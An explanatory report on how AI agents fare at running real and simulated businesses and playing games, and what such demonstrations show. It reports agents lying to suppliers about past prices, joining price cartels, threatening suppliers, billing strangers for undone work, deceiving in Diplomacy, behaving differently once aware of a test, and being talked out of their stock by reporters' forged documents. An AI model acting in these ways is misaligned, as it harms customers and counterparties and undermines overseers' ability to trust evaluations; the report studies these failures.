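Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested AI agents by having them run small businesses since early 2025. This involves many small jobs, and a mistake in one can spoil the others weeks later, whereas trading with real money repeats one kind of decision every few minutes. The company began with a simulated vending machine and moved on to real machines in offices. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each managed by an AI agent.

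### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the company's founders, describes a simulated vending machine business in which each step is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers on the web, orders from them by email, sets prices and collects the takings. A second program stands in for the person who would stock the machine, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies.

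The software simulates customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, a normal level of sales and an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. An agent that charges $2.40, or 20% more, loses 30% of its sales and sells seven cans. If each can costs $1, the daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. The software also adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the range of products, and adds random noise.

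A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it for five hours through a chat window.

| Contestant | Average result | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
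| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

*Final net worth of selected contestants, from Backlund and Petersson. Each started with $500.*

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played. That is plausible, but a single run by a beginner is too little evidence to confirm it.

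Most of the breakdowns began when the agent read a delivery date in a wholesaler's email and assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning. When the second program could not find them, a person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave a supplier one second to refund it before "total legal destruction". In its worst run, o3-mini wrote out its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.

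Limited memory may not explain why the models' sales stopped. Each model could see only its most recent 30,000 *tokens* (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one), but Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between the day this memory filled up and the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini also did worse when they gave it a larger memory. This evidence is thin, because they tested only nine models and ran each one five times.

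### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs replaced the test with a harder one later in 2025. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The agent is scored on its final bank balance, and its instructions include this rule.

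| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

*Selected scores from Andon Labs, late September 2026. Each model started with $500.*

The progress is large, even allowing for the longer run. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, and the best of these models made roughly a quarter of that. The exact order matters less, because Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.7 is within the margin of error on Opus 5's average, about $2,100 either way.

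The balances also leave out the cost of running the agents. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 in OpenAI fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Either simulated business could afford its fees, but a real shop with few customers might not be able to.

Andon Labs also reads the agents' reasoning and emails, and its findings are often unflattering to the developers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in view or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty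 times and rejected it every time.

Such conduct is hard to interpret if the model knows that the supplier is imaginary. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in November 2026, came only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model realised it was in a test and recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity and a reference price. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion may not fully explain the result, since Fable 5.1 had also scored poorly.

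Other evidence suggests that awareness of a test can change how Fable 5.2 behaves. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a programming task saying it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly moved. If this awareness also affects behaviour in Vending-Bench, a model could treat simulated suppliers better than real ones, or worse because it thinks nobody will suffer.

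AI companies use the benchmark in their publicity and reports. xAI showed a Vending-Bench score when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and Google showed a Vending-Bench 2 score for Gemini 3 that November. *Reality*, Latent Space's notes to an interview with the founders, points out that Andon Labs was the only outside evaluator with its own section in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The research group Epoch AI also lists the results in *Vending-Bench 2*, but it copies them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so its page is not a second measurement.

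### Project Vend

Anthropic was the first to try the idea with real goods. In spring 2025 it let Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that Claudius could search the web, take notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

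Claudius started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. These are real failures, but the customers were Anthropic employees, and Anthropic says some of them goaded it into bad sales for fun.

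For the second phase, Anthropic installed newer Claude models, improved the tools and added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and mostly stopped having weeks with negative margins. Because Anthropic changed the models and the setup around them at the same time, it is unclear how much each contributed to the profit. Rising scores on Vending-Bench 2 are better evidence that the models improved, because that benchmark gives every model the same tools.

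### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Late in 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine, also run by Claude, in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. It began with $1,000. One reporter persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it soon began giving things away, including a PlayStation. Anthropic then installed a newer version with Seymour Cash as chief executive. The reporters forged a document from the company's board removing Cash, and everything was free again. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

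This tested whether the agent could resist manipulation, and the agent clearly failed. The result is much weaker evidence of whether an agent can manage stock or set prices in an ordinary office, where few workers would forge board papers for a snack. But an AI-run shop open to the whole internet would soon meet people willing to do such things, so the failure matters for any business of that kind.

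### A shop and a café

| Business | Model | Starting budget | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then newer Claude models | about $1,000 | Andon Labs restocks | Loss, then profit |
| Wall Street Journal machine | Claude | $1,000 | Newsroom staff restock | Gave away its stock |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude | $100,000 | Shop staff; Andon Labs reviews dismissals | Losing money |
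| Andon Café, Stockholm | Gemini | over $21,000 | Baristas | Losing money |

*The real businesses. The budget for Andon Market comes from Komando.com and the café's from the Associated Press.*

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, a well-off shopping district. An AI agent called Luna manages the shop. Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026) credits Luna with signing the lease, negotiating with suppliers and hiring staff, though legally only a person or a company can hold a lease. Andon Labs does not seem to have published full accounts for the shop.

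The café opened eight days later, run by an agent called Mona. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) credits Mona with arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff, obtaining a permit for outdoor seating and opening accounts with bakeries. But Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

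By early May the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), which carried the Associated Press story, noted that much of the spending had gone on one-time costs. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 visitors a day. If the sales cover about two weeks, the café took in roughly $400 a day, or $5 to $8 per visitor, which is believable for coffee and a bun.

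*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café no longer draws a crowd. It makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and Mona's token costs often match or exceed the day's revenue. At $5 to $8 each, ten sales bring in at most $80, which would not pay one barista for a day in Stockholm. No manager could make a profit on so few sales by ordering supplies more carefully.

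### Whose failure is it?

Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, blames the strange orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona forgets placing it. A human manager would check the cupboard or the invoices. Mona's harness could have shown it a list of past orders before each new one, so the harness contributed as much to the glove order as the model did.

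The slump in customers has other possible causes. Many early visitors came because a computer ran the café, and that curiosity wears off. The location, the menu, the prices and the Swedish autumn may all have contributed, and Mona chose only some of these. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises a post in which Andon Labs says that high rents and wages make profit difficult at both sites, that the agents have clearly improved with each better model, and that it expects both businesses to become profitable.

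That forecast is reasonable for the ordering mistakes but much less certain for the rent. To find out how much Mona is to blame, Andon Labs could have an experienced human run the same café for a few months, or switch between two models while keeping the site, menu and staff the same. Neither comparison would be perfect, because the seasons and the café's novelty would change, but either would be better than none.

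A simulation avoids this problem because every model gets the same street and suppliers. Simulation also let Backlund and Petersson remove only the $2 daily fee, and they found that sales did not increase. A single shop is like one run picked at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's business grew in three of its five runs, so someone who saw only one of them would have had a 40% chance of seeing a business that didn't grow.

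Final balances leave out a lot, even when the simulation is run many times. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a rival simulation with several vending sites, points out that the final outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded. If the formula for customer behavior is wrong, every run will repeat the error. For example, no customer in Vending-Bench stops visiting the machine because the novelty has worn off.

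A real shop is good for finding problems that the designers of a simulation did not think of. For example, the dishonest suppliers and refund demands in Vending-Bench 2 came from Andon Labs' experience with real machines. A single success in a real shop can also show that an agent is able to do a task, as when Mona got a permit for the outdoor tables.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, tries to combine real money with repetition. Three models each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. They sold products such as funeral programmes and Christmas keepsakes. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses opened on 30 November 2026, that nobody was allowed to help, and that all 15 lost money.

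| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*Calculated from the results that Andon Labs lists for each business.*

Astra won without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Claude would have won by a wide margin if the agents had been ranked by sales. Three days is also too short for most businesses, since a new website has hardly any visitors and advertising has to earn back its cost almost immediately. A six-month test would measure business ability better.

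The rules also affected how the agents behaved. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages to strangers. Bottleneck Labs, another start-up, set no such limit when it gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. In its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431, most of it for work that one model, Qwen 3.8, had not done. The company cancelled the invoices immediately. In both tests, current models struggled to find paying customers within a few days, but only the second showed that some will spam and bill strangers when no rule forbids it.

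### Gloves, a dismissal and an empty shop

Most readers learned about these businesses through single incidents. In August 2026, Luna's first firing of an employee made headlines in several countries. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but had forgotten it, and someone had to remind it.

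Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna recommended dismissal after repeated warnings, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. "AI recommends dismissing worker who was late three times out of four" would have been a more accurate headline, but it would have attracted few readers. Most human managers would have acted sooner. The useful finding is the forgotten policy, which is the same kind of failure as the forgotten gloves.

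Barmann (2026) was unusually frank about the press's part in this. The article, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, on the local news site SFist, describes the shop as having "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" and admits that SFist was playing into the company's hands by reporting the story.

Reporters who later visited the shop found it duller. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the local news site SFGate's account of a September visit, when the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was quickly running out of money. Schäfer also reported losses in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, but described the staff as content. A single visit may fall on a quiet afternoon, so the café's sales figures, which cover many days, are firmer evidence.

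The jokes also came early. Landymore wrote in a May headline that Gemini was "inexorably" driving the café out of business, when the café had been open for less than four weeks and much of its spending had gone on one-time purchases. It was still open in November but still losing money, so the guess was partly right, though the evidence available in May could not have supported it.

### Marketing and safety

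Andon Labs says it wants to know when AI systems will be able to acquire money and other resources by themselves. An AI could use a profitable business to fund harmful aims, so an early warning would be valuable. There is good reason to think the company means this, because Backlund and Petersson gave the same reason in February 2025, before they had a shop to publicise, and warned that developers might use their benchmark to build the abilities it was meant to detect.

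But a concern for safety does not require a named café with a large screen showing the day's takings. An agent could have run an anonymous shop, and the results would have been cleaner without customers who came to see the AI. The public version does let outsiders visit without an invitation and check that it exists. It also brings the company attention whether the agent does well or badly, and the gloves probably attracted more attention than good bookkeeping would have.

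That attention became more valuable in September 2026, when Andon Labs began offering outsiders access to Pion, the platform that runs its businesses. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, banking and a web browser, and customers join through a waiting list. The company says other people's businesses will let it study far more kinds of business than it could run itself. It accepts that many unattended AI businesses would cause more accidents, and says strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

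Pion could serve that purpose, but it gives Andon Labs a commercial reason to want people to believe that AI-run businesses will soon work. It also complicates the company's role as an evaluator. Vending-Bench tests models that other companies built, and Andon Labs has published poor results for Anthropic, its partner in Project Vend, but its reports on Luna, Mona and the 15 online businesses are partly tests of its own product. So far it has not hidden the bad results. The web page for its newest benchmark opens with a list of all 15 businesses and how much each one lost.

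## AI playing games before an audience

A video game can demand as many small decisions as running a shop, but it is more fun to watch, and a tester can restart it from the same point at any time. Since early 2025, viewers have watched language models play Pokémon on live streams, the board game Diplomacy, and chess and poker on a Google-owned platform. Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which could each play only one game, these models also write emails and software, so people are tempted to treat their play as evidence of general ability.

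### How a language model plays Pokémon

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s, the player explores a map, trains creatures to fight, gets through mazes and wins eight badges before facing the final champions. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, began connecting Claude to the game as a side project in 2024. He wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Part of his inspiration was a 2014 stream on which 1.16 million people typed button presses into the chat.

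The harness lets the model see the game and press the buttons. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the information page of a similar stream, describes the cycle. The harness takes a screenshot, lays a grid over it and sends it to the model with facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position. The model chooses a button, and the harness presses it, waits for the game to update and takes the next screenshot. Roughly every 100 actions, a summary replaces the older messages.

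Because the model loses the details, it depends heavily on its notes. In Hershey's harness, Claude keeps them in a "knowledge base". *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an outsider's description of the stream, reports that Claude's standing instructions are to trust these notes over its own knowledge of the game. A bad or lost note can therefore hurt its play. One viewer recalled that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote down what a floor switch looked like, used the note to solve later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying up.

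### Claude's harness and Gemini's

Anthropic used Claude's progress in Pokémon Red to promote Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. On 28 March Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. Within weeks Gemini had progressed nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions (68,000 against 215,000). It finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a clip of the victory.

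The two models were working with very different help.

| | Claude's stream | Gemini's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Current screen only | Text map of every area explored so far |
| Finding a route | A tool walks to a chosen point on the screen | A second copy of Gemini plans routes across the explored map |
| Other helpers in 2025 | A second Claude that criticised its play | A critic, and a specialist for boulder puzzles |

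*The main differences between the harnesses in spring 2025.*

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, an April 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains why this mattered. Both models were bad at reading the game's blocky pictures, but Gemini had a text map that let it avoid much of that difficulty. With the route planner, it could probably cross a familiar maze in a turn or two, while Claude might wander all day and lose track of its goal. Zhang added the planner mid-run, on 14 April, and Gemini then solved a maze it had previously failed to solve.

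Zhang disclosed all of this and asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. He ran the game again with a fixed harness, and Gemini finished in 406 hours. The improved harness probably contributed much to this result, but Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini, and luck varies between runs.

People who follow these streams disagree about how much help is fair. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* argues that Claude's simpler harness gives the best test of the underlying model. Zhang answers that people build a map in their heads as they play, so a written map only makes up for something the models lack. Both positions are reasonable, because a simple harness is better for finding out what a model can do alone, and an elaborate one is better for finding out what a skilled engineer can get from it. The streams could not show which model was better, since they used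 different harnesses as well as different models.

### From a year of failure to a win by sight

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes what had stopped earlier versions. Opus 4.5 spent weeks searching an office building for a key card that was lying on the floor, because it treated items on the ground as worthless. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got permanently stuck in a cave where the player must push boulders onto switches, but Opus 4.7 could recognise the switches.

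Even this comparison between versions of Claude is uncertain. Hershey had added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots and let the model press more buttons per turn, but he had also removed some older aids, including the critic. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away an item that teaches a creature to dig out of caves, because earlier models had repeatedly lost their progress on the puzzles by digging out. Gemini had won about two months earlier with a harness comparable to Claude's.

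Anthropic made a much stronger claim in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and announced that the model had "completed the game with vision alone", without maps or navigation aids. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, by a blogger who had built a minimal harness, points out that Anthropic published no harness code, step count, cost or number of attempts. One success shows that Fable 5 can finish the game this way, but not how reliably. Finishing it at all is a big advance on models that could hardly leave the first room unaided.

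### Attempts at a common harness

According to the LessWrong post from April 2025, a fair comparison of complete games would need at least ten playthroughs per model and perhaps a year's work, by which time newer models would have replaced the ones being tested. Researchers have therefore used shorter tasks.

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harness and timed them to the first gym leader in a later game, Pokémon Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so viewers can learn little from a single streamed run. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. Without a harness, models made practically no progress.

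Speed also affected the ranking, because the game kept running while the models computed their moves. In a related contest for outside teams, the entry that needed the fewest steps (649) ranked only fifth by time.

Newer models have done better with less specialised help. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) ran every model in OpenCode, a general programming harness, and counted the frames of Pokémon Blue that passed before the first badge. The human record is equivalent to about 11 minutes of play. Claude Opus 5 took about 45 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol took 79 minutes and Grok 4.6 took just over two hours. The researchers then gave the models a recording of Opus 5's run and 200 rounds to edit it into a faster one, but the models hardly improved it.

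These projects standardise the harness within each study, but the public streams still have no shared standard. Even a common harness may suit one model better than another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested two leading models in the same four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
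| DSH | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |

*Scores from Finding the Right Fit.*

All the scores are multiples of 1/63, so the test apparently had 63 tasks. With so few, Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, but the drop from 57% to 30% is much too large to be. Someone who had tried only PI would have thought Astra twice as good.

The effect isn't always so large. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on AI research tasks and found the same order in all three harness settings, although some models' results became steadier. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) sensibly compares models only within the same harness. The Terminal-Bench results suggest that a ranking should also be tested in several harnesses before anyone treats it as a fact about the models.

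### AI Diplomacy and tests as memes

In 2025 the media company Every staged matches in which AI models played Diplomacy, a board game without dice about the control of Europe in 1901. Players negotiate in private, promise each other support and then submit orders that may break those promises. A player wins by holding 18 key territories, called supply centres. Viewers could read the models' messages beside the map and compare them with what the models did.

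In the talk *Benchmarks Are Memes* (Duffy, 2025), Alex Duffy, who leads AI training and consulting at Every, described a match in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with Claude Opus's support. OpenAI's o3 persuaded Opus to withdraw that support by proposing a four-way tie, which the rules did not allow. o3 then turned on Opus, eliminated it and won. It had written in its private diary that it was deliberately misleading another player.

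That is good evidence that o3 could deceive other models in a game that rewards deception. Duffy's broader comparisons are much weaker. He says no Claude model won any of the games he tried, but he doesn't say how many he tried. Diplomacy has seven players, so a model with a one-in-seven chance of winning each game would win none of 15 games about 10% of the time.

Duffy mainly argues that such games affect AI research by spreading as memes, in the original sense of ideas that pass from person to person. Someone invents a memorable test, other people repeat it, AI companies train or test their models on it, and eventually the models do so well that it stops being useful. One of his examples is Simon Willison's request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, which appeared in the keynote of Google's annual conference about a year after Willison started using it. Another is counting the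 letter r in "strawberry", which models used to get wrong. If Duffy is right, one person with a good idea can influence what the most powerful models learn to do.

Anthropic and Google both used Pokémon in their publicity, but it is harder to establish whether they then trained their models for it. Models improved at many tasks between 2025 and 2026, including ones that nobody had made famous, and there is no evidence that Anthropic trained Claude specifically on Pokémon. The game's fame could matter even without such training, because the models' training data already included online walkthroughs.

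Comparing a famous game with an obscure one of the same kind could help separate these explanations. Fujinuma and colleagues paired Super Mario with SuperTux, a free game with similar gameplay. The models came closest to the human record in SuperTux, so the result doesn't suggest that Mario's fame helped them. But fewer people compete at SuperTux, so its record is probably easier to approach.

### The chess exhibition of August 2025

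Kaggle, a Google company that runs data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025. It opened with a three-day knockout chess tournament for eight language models. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reports that all four first-round matches ended 4–0. In the semifinals, OpenAI's o3 beat o4-mini, also from OpenAI, 4–0, while xAI's Grok 4 needed a tie-break game to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*.

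Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and the grandmaster David Howell commentated on the final, which o3 won 4–0. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* treated the match as a proxy battle between OpenAI and xAI and described the commentary as derisive. The chess column in The Spectator (2025) was more balanced. Its writer found the openings sensible, presumably because the models were repeating what they had read, but the later play full of serious errors. The writer nevertheless considered the games a huge improvement on those of a couple of years earlier.

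Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had said that the tournament was only a sample, and that the official ranking would come from every model playing every other. Each pair played more than 40 games, mostly off the stream. Chessdom (2025) reports the resulting estimated human-equivalent ratings as 1686 for o3, about the level of a decent club player, and 1395 for Grok 4.

Under the Elo formula used in chess, a player rated 291 points higher wins about 84% of games, ignoring draws, and so has about a 50% chance (0.84^4) of winning four in a row. The score in the final was therefore quite likely, but it would have been even more likely if o3 had been 600 points stronger, so viewers could not judge the size of the gap. They learned even less about the four models that lost in the first round, because those models never played one another.

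### What the large round-robin found

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues published a much larger set of results that September in *Game Arena* (2026). They tested models available in February 2026 on chess, poker and Werewolf, and every model played every other under the same conditions.

In chess, each of the 55 pairs played 40 games, 20 with each colour. The harness gave a model the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If the model made an illegal move, it received only a notice that the move was illegal and had three more tries before it lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 often needed more than ten.

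The researchers calculated ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which Chatbot Arena also uses, and set the weakest model at zero. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew random samples from the games played, recalculated the ratings and took the range that contained 95% of the results. Gemini 3 Pro's rating was 1325, with a range from 1217 to 1428. Gemini 3 Flash's was 1297, so even 40 games per pair were not enough to show which was better. In a second version, games began from 20 different openings, and Flash finished slightly ahead.

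An ordinary chess program then evaluated the positions. Its evaluations showed that the models were nearly level in the opening and that the gaps between them widened later, when most of the illegal moves also occurred. The Spectator's writer had noticed the same pattern in the exhibition, so an expert watching a few games could learn something true about how the models played.

Poker involves far more luck, so each of the 45 pairs played 20,000 hands. The software dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice and swapped the players' cards the second time, so both got the same good and bad hands. A model that made two illegal actions in a row had to check or fold. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a margin of 7 either way. With only 3,800 hands per model, about the number in a 2025 online poker event, the margin would have been roughly 48 either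 way, and the win would have been hard to tell from breaking even.

In Werewolf, two of eight players secretly try to eliminate the others, who discuss their suspicions and vote someone out each day. The researchers analysed 31,472 games. A player's chance of winning depends on its role, so they compared models within each role and gave more weight to roles in which the models' results reliably differed.

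| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 (1st of 11) | −15 (8th of 10) | 1st of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (4th) | +47 (1st) | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 773 (5th) | +27 (3rd) | 7th |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (7th) | −95 (10th) | 8th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (8th) | +18 (4th) | 4th |

*Selected results from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. Poker winnings are in big blinds.*

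Google had an interest in these results, and its models came first and second in two of the three games. The researchers also adjusted the Werewolf rules using games in which Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts, until the villagers' share of wins fell from 73% to 57%. This could have favoured Gemini, though the changes, such as forbidding the doctor to protect itself, do not obviously suit any one model. Google's models did badly at poker, and an OpenAI model won the opening exhibition. The researchers released the harness and the full records of the games, so a rival can check the results.

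### A knockout and a table from the same players

The poker results show that a knockout bracket can give a very misleading picture of which models play best. GPT-5 mini finished last by a long way, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. If the two had met in the first round of a knockout, Gemini would probably have been eliminated and GPT-5 mini would have looked like the better player. Grok 4 came third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It ranked high because it won a lot of money from weak players, which would not have helped it in a knockout.

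Even the best player, GPT-5.2, would usually fail to win an eight-player knockout tournament. It won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. The tournament has three rounds, so if each round were one such match, GPT-5.2 would win the tournament between 0.57^3 and 0.76^3 of the time, or about 19% to 44%.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues accept this, and write that they provide brackets "for public communication" and base their analysis on the full round-robin. This is a good compromise, because the public gets a final with a winner and the measurement comes from thousands of games that few people would watch. In early 2026, Google scheduled the release of its poker ranking for just after the tournament final, when people were most likely to be paying attention (*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026).

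The researchers also plan to give more games to closely matched pairs and fewer to lopsided ones. This would make the ranking more precise at the same cost, and close matches are also better to watch. It is harder to be both fast and rigorous. The exhibition made the news the same day, but the paper appeared seven months after the researchers had chosen their models, and by then newer ones had replaced most of them.

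Pokémon would be harder to convert, because a full game takes so long and much of its appeal is in following one player's struggles. Less famous games would reduce the problem of memorised walkthroughs, but streams of them have drawn far less interest. The simplest improvement would be for a company that shows off a successful run to publish the harness and the number of failed runs.

### What game skill predicts

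Google's launch post describes planning and adapting in a game as "analogous to the thinking needed to solve complex challenges in science and business". Game Arena's own results give reason to doubt this, since skill did not carry over reliably even from chess to poker. Gemini 3 Pro folded too readily for a two-player game, a habit that could not have shown up in chess. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the best programming models of its time but played chess worse than GPT-5 mini.

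Karten and colleagues measured the connection more directly by comparing 16 models' results in Pokémon battles with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.45 and the highest was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two tests ranked the models in the same order. The researchers call battling "nearly orthogonal" to the other tests, meaning almost unrelated. That description is too strong for correlations of this size, though they are still too low to justify choosing a model for office work by its battle record.

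How a model fails may be more informative than its score. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in one mansion in Pokémon Red, partly because it kept writing mistakes into its notes and then relying on them. An agent that manages inventory or a long programming job also has to rely on its own records, and a similar weakness caused Mona's repeated orders at the Stockholm café. A company that saw this on a stream would have good reason to check for it in its own trials.

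## What is known about the effect on public and investor beliefs

People who watch a model win at chess or a robot run a half-marathon may form a new opinion of AI. To find out whether the event changed their minds, a researcher has to know what they would have thought without it. Random assignment gives the best evidence, because if chance decides who watches a video, viewers and non-viewers should otherwise differ only by luck. Share prices are the next best evidence because traders revise them every minute, but other news reaches traders on the same days. Polls and counts of news articles describe what people believe and read, but provide very little evidence of why.

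### Judging a machine by one result

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* comes fairly close to testing a demonstration. In this 2025 experiment, 470 people were randomly assigned to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. People who saw the models presented as companions credited them with more mental capacities, from a list that included having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. All the videos were about the same kind of software, so the presentation alone changed beliefs. However, these beliefs about mental capacities are different from beliefs about whether a chatbot can do a job such as accounting.

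To study beliefs about AI's ability, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and did no worse on problems people found hard. They then paid 911 people to predict its results as accurately as they could. These people expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

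In one experiment, about 800 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. Seeing it solve a problem that nearly everyone gets wrong raised their expectations by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them by about five points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Both adjustments would make sense for a human pupil, but they were mistakes here because a problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to ChatGPT's chances of success. A company that films its AI doing something most people find very hard is therefore showing them the kind of success that raises their expectations most, regardless of how well the AI does on other tasks.

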